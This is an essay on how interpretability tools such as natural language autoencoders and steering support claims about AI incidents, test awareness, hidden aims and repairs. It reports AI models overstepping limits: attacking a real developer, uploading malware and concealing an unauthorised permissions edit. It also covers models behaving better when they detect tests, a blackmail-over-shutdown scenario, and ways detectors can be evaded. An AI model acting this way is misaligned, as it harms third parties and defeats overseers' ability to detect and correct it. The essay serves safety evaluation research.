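A monitor only has to raise the right alerts. Once something has gone wrong, people also want to know what caused it, whether the model will behave well in situations nobody has tested, whether it has a hidden aim, and whether a repair removed the fault or only masked it. Developers and government testers faced all these questions about Anthropic's Claude models in 2026. Some of their evidence came from a new way of reading activations.

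### Turning an activation into a paragraph

A probe answers one question that a researcher chose in advance. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that instead turns an activation into a paragraph of ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model stays frozen. Researchers run text through it and save an activation, $h$.
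2. The verbaliser receives $h$ and writes an explanation of it.
3. The reconstructor receives only the explanation and produces an activation, $\hat{h}$.

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an activation, so training instead rewards explanations from which the reconstructor can produce an $\hat{h}$ close to the original activation $h$. The explanations are useless at first, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that they grow more informative as reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser and reconstructor together, even though only the reconstruction is scored.

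An explanation needs a good deal of information about the activation to score well, but it can score well with false sentences in it. Suppose an activation had just two numbers, one for the topic of the text and one for whether the text looks like a test, and that its value was (10, 1). If an explanation gets the topic right and the test wrong, the reconstructor might produce (10, −1). The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 is a perfect match, is

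$\dfrac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{101} \times \sqrt{101}} = \dfrac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$

An explanation's score can drop only slightly when the sentence that matters most to a safety auditor is false. A false sentence may not lower the score at all if the reconstructor has learned to ignore sentences of that kind. In an example from Anthropic, an explanation quoted "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain the phrase. Anyone can catch that error by reading the text, but a description of the model's reasoning can't be checked that way.

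Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and nobody knew why. The NLA explanations helped researchers find the training data that caused it. That data is good corroboration because researchers can inspect it without an NLA. The explanations would have been useful for suggesting where to look even if many of their sentences had been wrong.

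Other findings from the audits are harder to corroborate. In one simulated test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds information it could use to blackmail him. In some runs, the model didn't blackmail him and wrote nothing about being tested, yet NLA explanations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". No file exists that could settle whether that explanation is right. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many explanations and try to confirm them with other methods before relying on them.

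Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case with two kinds of internal evidence. Claude Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file it wasn't supposed to change, then removed the code with a comment that made the removal look like innocent tidying. Representations that researchers had labelled "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and a verbaliser described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection". The agreement is some evidence of concealment, since the two tools can fail in different ways. But both tools use the same activations, and both might respond simply to the model deleting traces of a permissions change. As with any reverse inference, a researcher would want to know how often the same readings appear when a model tidies up after an edit it was allowed to make.

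### What caused the incident?

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it proposed a malicious change to a real developer's software and created fake accounts to press for its approval. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

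The model's written reasoning called the developer a simulated persona, which suggests that it attacked a real person because it mistook him for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long runs, software periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the developer was real and unconnected to the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

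With about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every observed run. When a section headed DO NOT ATTACK was also added, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Better information about the developer changed the model's answers but not its actions, while an explicit prohibition mostly did change its actions. This is strong evidence against the simple explanation, but it isn't quite conclusive. The reruns were simulated, and the model may have noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment for that reason. A model may also draw on different information when answering a question than when continuing an attack.

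Evidence from inside the model might help here, and a similar incident shows how much it can add. A misconfigured exercise gave Mythos 5 access to the open internet, although its prompt said it had none. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted this as the reason for the model's behaviour. By September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) had concluded that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

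Behavioural tests provided most of the evidence for the change of view. Separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly did so for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it took actions outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. (That 45% is also a reminder of what "caused" can mean. From the same starting point, the model went ahead in fewer than half the reruns, so any cause could only have made the incident more likely.)

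Anthropic then looked for signs that the activations didn't match the model's words. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. Where the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, weaker than Poldrack's for Broca's area. A second sign came from NLAs, whose explanations indicated that the environment was real for 44 (19%) of the 234 actions in which the model referred to it as simulated. This figure needs its own comparison, such as how often NLAs produce the same reading during an exercise that really is simulated.

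NLAs also produced phrases such as "building a justification for continuing" for 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model described its actions as harmless. Anthropic points out that the phrase may only describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated. In a similar incident with an unreleased research model, answers in which the model stopped served as a control. NLAs didn't reliably show the pattern in those answers, but did show it in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack real targets but carried on with its task. If the answers in which it stopped were the remaining 15 of the 225, a pattern occurring at the same 4.8% rate would be absent from all 15 about half the time.

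Anthropic called the internal evidence "weakly suggestive", which seems right. It fits the theory that the model had some indication that its targets were real, but it doesn't show that this information influenced the attack or that a wish to continue produced the arguments. To test either claim, researchers would have to change the proposed cause inside the model as it decides. They could, for example, strengthen a direction for "this is real" and check whether the attacks stop, and whether they continue when random directions of the same length are strengthened instead.

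The best evidence about causes concerns what Anthropic calls momentum. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The effect gets weaker with each turn of the model's own activity, as the momentum theory predicts, and the same pattern appeared in two other incidents. But the experiment doesn't show how a few turns of activity outweigh an instruction, and the theory doesn't explain where the tendency came from. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause.

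Some causes lay outside the model. Neither incident would have happened without an internet connection. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of AISI's exercises also contained an error that put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In seven of the ten runs with these faulty instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack by the forbidden route. Fixing the exercises and cutting the connection can prevent a repeat even if nobody explains the model's part in the incidents.

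### Will it behave well where nobody has tested it?

Removing the internet connection protects only during the exercise. In other settings, people have to predict how the model will behave, mostly from tests. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than elsewhere.

Anthropic used NLAs to estimate how often such recognition occurs when the model doesn't mention it. The explanations showed signs of it 16% of the time in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while writing code, and for 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The figure was under 1% in real Claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

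The comparison with real conversations is a useful control because it shows that NLAs don't find test awareness everywhere. But SWE-bench consists of programming tasks, while Claude.ai conversations cover many subjects, so part of the gap might come from the subject matter. Real programming work would be a closer match. The figures also don't show whether recognising a test changes what the model does.

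Steering can test that. In the earlier case of Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a direction for test awareness raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. A developer who had seen only the 0% would have been too confident. But the 8% isn't a forecast for real use either. Some of the increase might come from steering disturbing the model in general, and researchers could measure that effect by steering along random directions, as Raj did.

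Steering with random directions can't rule out that the chosen direction also represents a more general suspicion that something is wrong with a request. If it does, that suspicion would make the model cautious with real users as well. Subtracting the direction would then remove a safeguard, and the steered model would behave worse than the released one. To check, researchers could subtract the direction on requests that are suspicious but obviously real.

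The same problem came up when newer models did better in reconstructions of the 2026 incidents. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suggested that better training might explain the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised that they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues thought such recognition might partly explain the good behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning more often mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment.

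The two explanations predict different results. If researchers suppress test awareness in both the old and the new models, the gap should remain if training caused it and shrink if awareness did. An internal direction is useful here, even though nobody knows how the model computes it, because it lets researchers separate two possible causes that ordinary tests do not distinguish. But suppressing test awareness addresses only one difference between tests and real use. Real conversations may also be longer, the tools may be unfamiliar, or a user may try something that no tester has thought of.

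When a model has detected that it is being tested, its bad behaviour should count for more than its good behaviour. A model that behaves well because it has detected the test may behave worse elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues advise against discounting bad behaviour on the grounds that the model attacked only because it had classified the situation as unreal. Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated when they were real people, so such a description is a poor reason to expect restraint in real use.

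Knowing a model's mechanism could support a forecast better than any number of tests. For example, knowing how the adding network stores its sum lets us predict that it will fail on 12 + 9. Nobody knows what mechanism determines whether a large model stays within its instructions. Until someone does, the best support for a forecast is a record of correct predictions that researchers made before testing new conditions. A developer can also release a model to a few users first and compare its behavior with the forecast.

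### Does it have a hidden aim?

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and finds no misconduct. If the true rate of misconduct is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. It falls to 5% when

$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \dfrac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$

The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 cases in a million runs. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs would pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the developer recognises misconduct every time. If reviewers notice only half the cases, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

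The limit applies only to situations like those in the tests. Suppose that 1% of real use is of a kind the tests left out. In the worst case the model misbehaves every time there, and the limit for all use becomes

$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 100\% \approx 1.1\%$

More tests of the same kind can't bring this below 1%. The model that promoted Bird Labs only to enterprise customers would have passed any number of tests that identified the user as being on the free tier.

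An aim might leave traces inside a model even when it doesn't affect behaviour. But failing to find a "deception feature" is weaker evidence than 3,000 clean tests, because a developer who has run the tests at least knows what they covered. The feature might be missing from the autoencoder's dictionary, as most features were for three of the four designs in the artificial test described earlier. It might also be inactive on the prompts the researchers used, or have a misleading label. NLAs are hard to apply to a whole transcript, because they write hundreds of tokens about each activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining every position in a 100,000-token transcript would take 30 million tokens, so auditors read only a sample.

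A model can also have a hidden aim without having a feature for it. Suppose it has one feature for enterprise customers and another for requests to recommend a supplier. An honest sales assistant might need both. But if the model promotes a particular company whenever both are active, the hidden aim lies in how it combines them. Someone could read a complete and correct list of the model's features and find nothing suspicious.

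A failed search is more reassuring the more often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Anthropic measured this success rate in an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The auditor had to identify the motivation without seeing the training data responsible. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

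This is a large improvement, but a search that succeeds 15% of the time misses the aim in the other 85%. Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and never reports one that isn't there. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is

$\dfrac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 8.6\%$

The failed search has barely changed the auditor's opinion. If a search that finds 95% of hidden aims had found nothing, the auditor's estimate of the probability of a hidden aim would have fallen to 0.6%. Ten failed searches, each with a 15% chance of finding such an aim, would lower it to 2.1% if their misses were independent. If they all miss the aim for the same reason, such as a tool that can't express that kind of aim, the other nine add no evidence to the first.

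Developers can estimate a tool's success rate by having one team plant hidden aims for another to find. As with planted examples of deception, the result applies to aims like the planted ones, and an aim that arises by accident in training may be harder to find than a planted fondness for chocolate. Questioning the model is also an imperfect test, because its answers can depend on who it is told will read them. During the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

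A company that wants to argue that a model has no serious hidden aim therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment that is unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely". It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to go wrong, the training these models received, and the results of the alignment assessment. None has to be conclusive, and together they can support a stronger conclusion than any one alone if they don't share a weakness. But several may depend on tests that a model could recognise as tests, and the report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

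For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report makes the more modest claim that the expected harm is low. This caution is appropriate because pervasive misconduct should show up in almost any large set of tests, while misconduct that needs an unusual trigger may not. The incidents of 2026 support it too. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5, and that it had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

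### Has the fault gone, or is it only hidden?

Developers can use a feature's location to try to remove a known fault. They can subtract a direction, switch off some components, or train the model until the feature no longer appears. Each method may stop the behaviour in the tests that revealed it. But information that one probe can no longer detect may remain along other directions, and later components may compensate for one that has been switched off.

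Training against a detector is even riskier. Suppose developers penalised Mythos Preview whenever the "concealment" feature was active. The model might learn not to conceal its changes, or it might learn to conceal them without activating the feature. The feature would be inactive in both cases, so to tell them apart the developers would need evidence that wasn't used in training, such as a comparison of the files before and after each run.

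A partial repair can look complete if the test is too short or too small. The scope reminder worked 90% of the time on the model's next action but only 40% of the time three turns later, and the run that led to the PyPI upload had more than 1,800 actions. The DO NOT ATTACK section stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. A smaller trial could easily have missed the three failures, since at a 12% failure rate, five runs in a row would all succeed about 53% of the time.

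Researchers can make a stronger case that they have removed a fault if they start with what caused it. In the audit of Opus 4.6, researchers could trace the switches of language to training data. They could then train one fresh copy without those data, and another that keeps them but leaves out an equal amount of unrelated data. If only the first copy doesn't switch languages, the data caused the fault, and that copy never acquired it. This experiment takes a lot of compute for a large model, but researchers don't need to know how the model chose its language to run it.

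Often there is no such culprit. For the biased reasoning behind the PyPI incident, Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the problem on a test the training hadn't used. This is more convincing than improvement on the training exercises themselves. It would be more convincing still if the model's actions improved along with its written arguments, because a model could learn to write fewer bad justifications and attack just as often. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models explicitly considered the harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, so a model that writes no bad argument may still attack.

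Developers can also try to bring the fault back by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, continuing the run for many more turns, or training the model a little more on related tasks. If the fault returns after a few training examples, when an unaffected model would need thousands to acquire it, much of what produced it was probably still there. If it doesn't return, concluding that it is gone is again an argument from absence, but one based on a deliberate attempt to find the fault.

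The table sets out the least evidence that would support each conclusion, and the mistake people most often make instead.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Common overreach |
|---|---|---|
| This caused the incident | In reruns from the point of decision, changing the proposed cause changes the action, and comparable changes to other things don't | Treating the model's stated reasons, or a feature that was active at the time, as its motive |
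| The model will behave well in untested conditions | Correct predictions, made in advance, about new kinds of situation, including some the model doesn't take for tests | Treating a clean test record as a forecast for real use |
| It has no hidden aim | Searches that find most planted aims, tests that cover the conditions of use, and an estimate of the remaining risk | Reporting that nobody found a deception feature |
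| The fault has gone | The behaviour stays away on new inputs, late in long runs and after brief retraining, according to evidence not used for the repair | Switching off one direction, or training until the detector is silent |

### A brain scan or one more check

There is disagreement about how far interpretability will ever meet these standards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models that would have a high probability of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, fix what they found and scan it again. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027.

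The comparison with medicine is fair, because a scan can be very useful before anyone fully understands the disease. But doctors know how far to trust a clear scan because they have compared scans with biopsies, operations and patients' later outcomes. Nobody has a collection of confirmed natural cases of hidden aims to compare results with. A success rate of 12% to 15% in an auditing game is much better than 3%, but it is still far from reliable.

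Neel Nanda took the opposite view of reliability in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that showing the absence of deception is especially hard with tools that miss things and introduce errors, and that purely behavioural methods are unlikely to be reliable enough either. He still wanted to keep interpretability as one of several layers of defence. Later evidence mostly supports him. NLAs have produced useful leads, but in its September assessment Anthropic trusted the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions more than its interpretability results.

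In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott questioned the effort to explain models from the bottom up, arguing that large networks are complex systems whose behaviour may not reduce to a short account of their parts. They recommended studying high-level representations, such as a pattern for honesty across a whole layer, and using them to monitor and control models. This approach suits purposes that only require locating a concept, and the direction for test awareness is a good example of its use. But claims about causes or untested conditions still need evidence about mechanism. That evidence could also be high-level. For example, Anthropic explained momentum without mentioning neurons, and its account makes predictions that researchers can test with reruns.

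Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the risks of mechanistic interpretability and warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly". Even a helpful tool could leave a developer worse off. Suppose, hypothetically, that ordinary tests catch 60% of serious faults and a new scan catches 30% of those the tests miss. Together they catch 72%. If the scan makes the developer confident enough to cut back on testing, so that the tests catch only 40% and the scan still catches 30% of the rest, the total falls to 58%, less than the 60% the tests originally caught alone.
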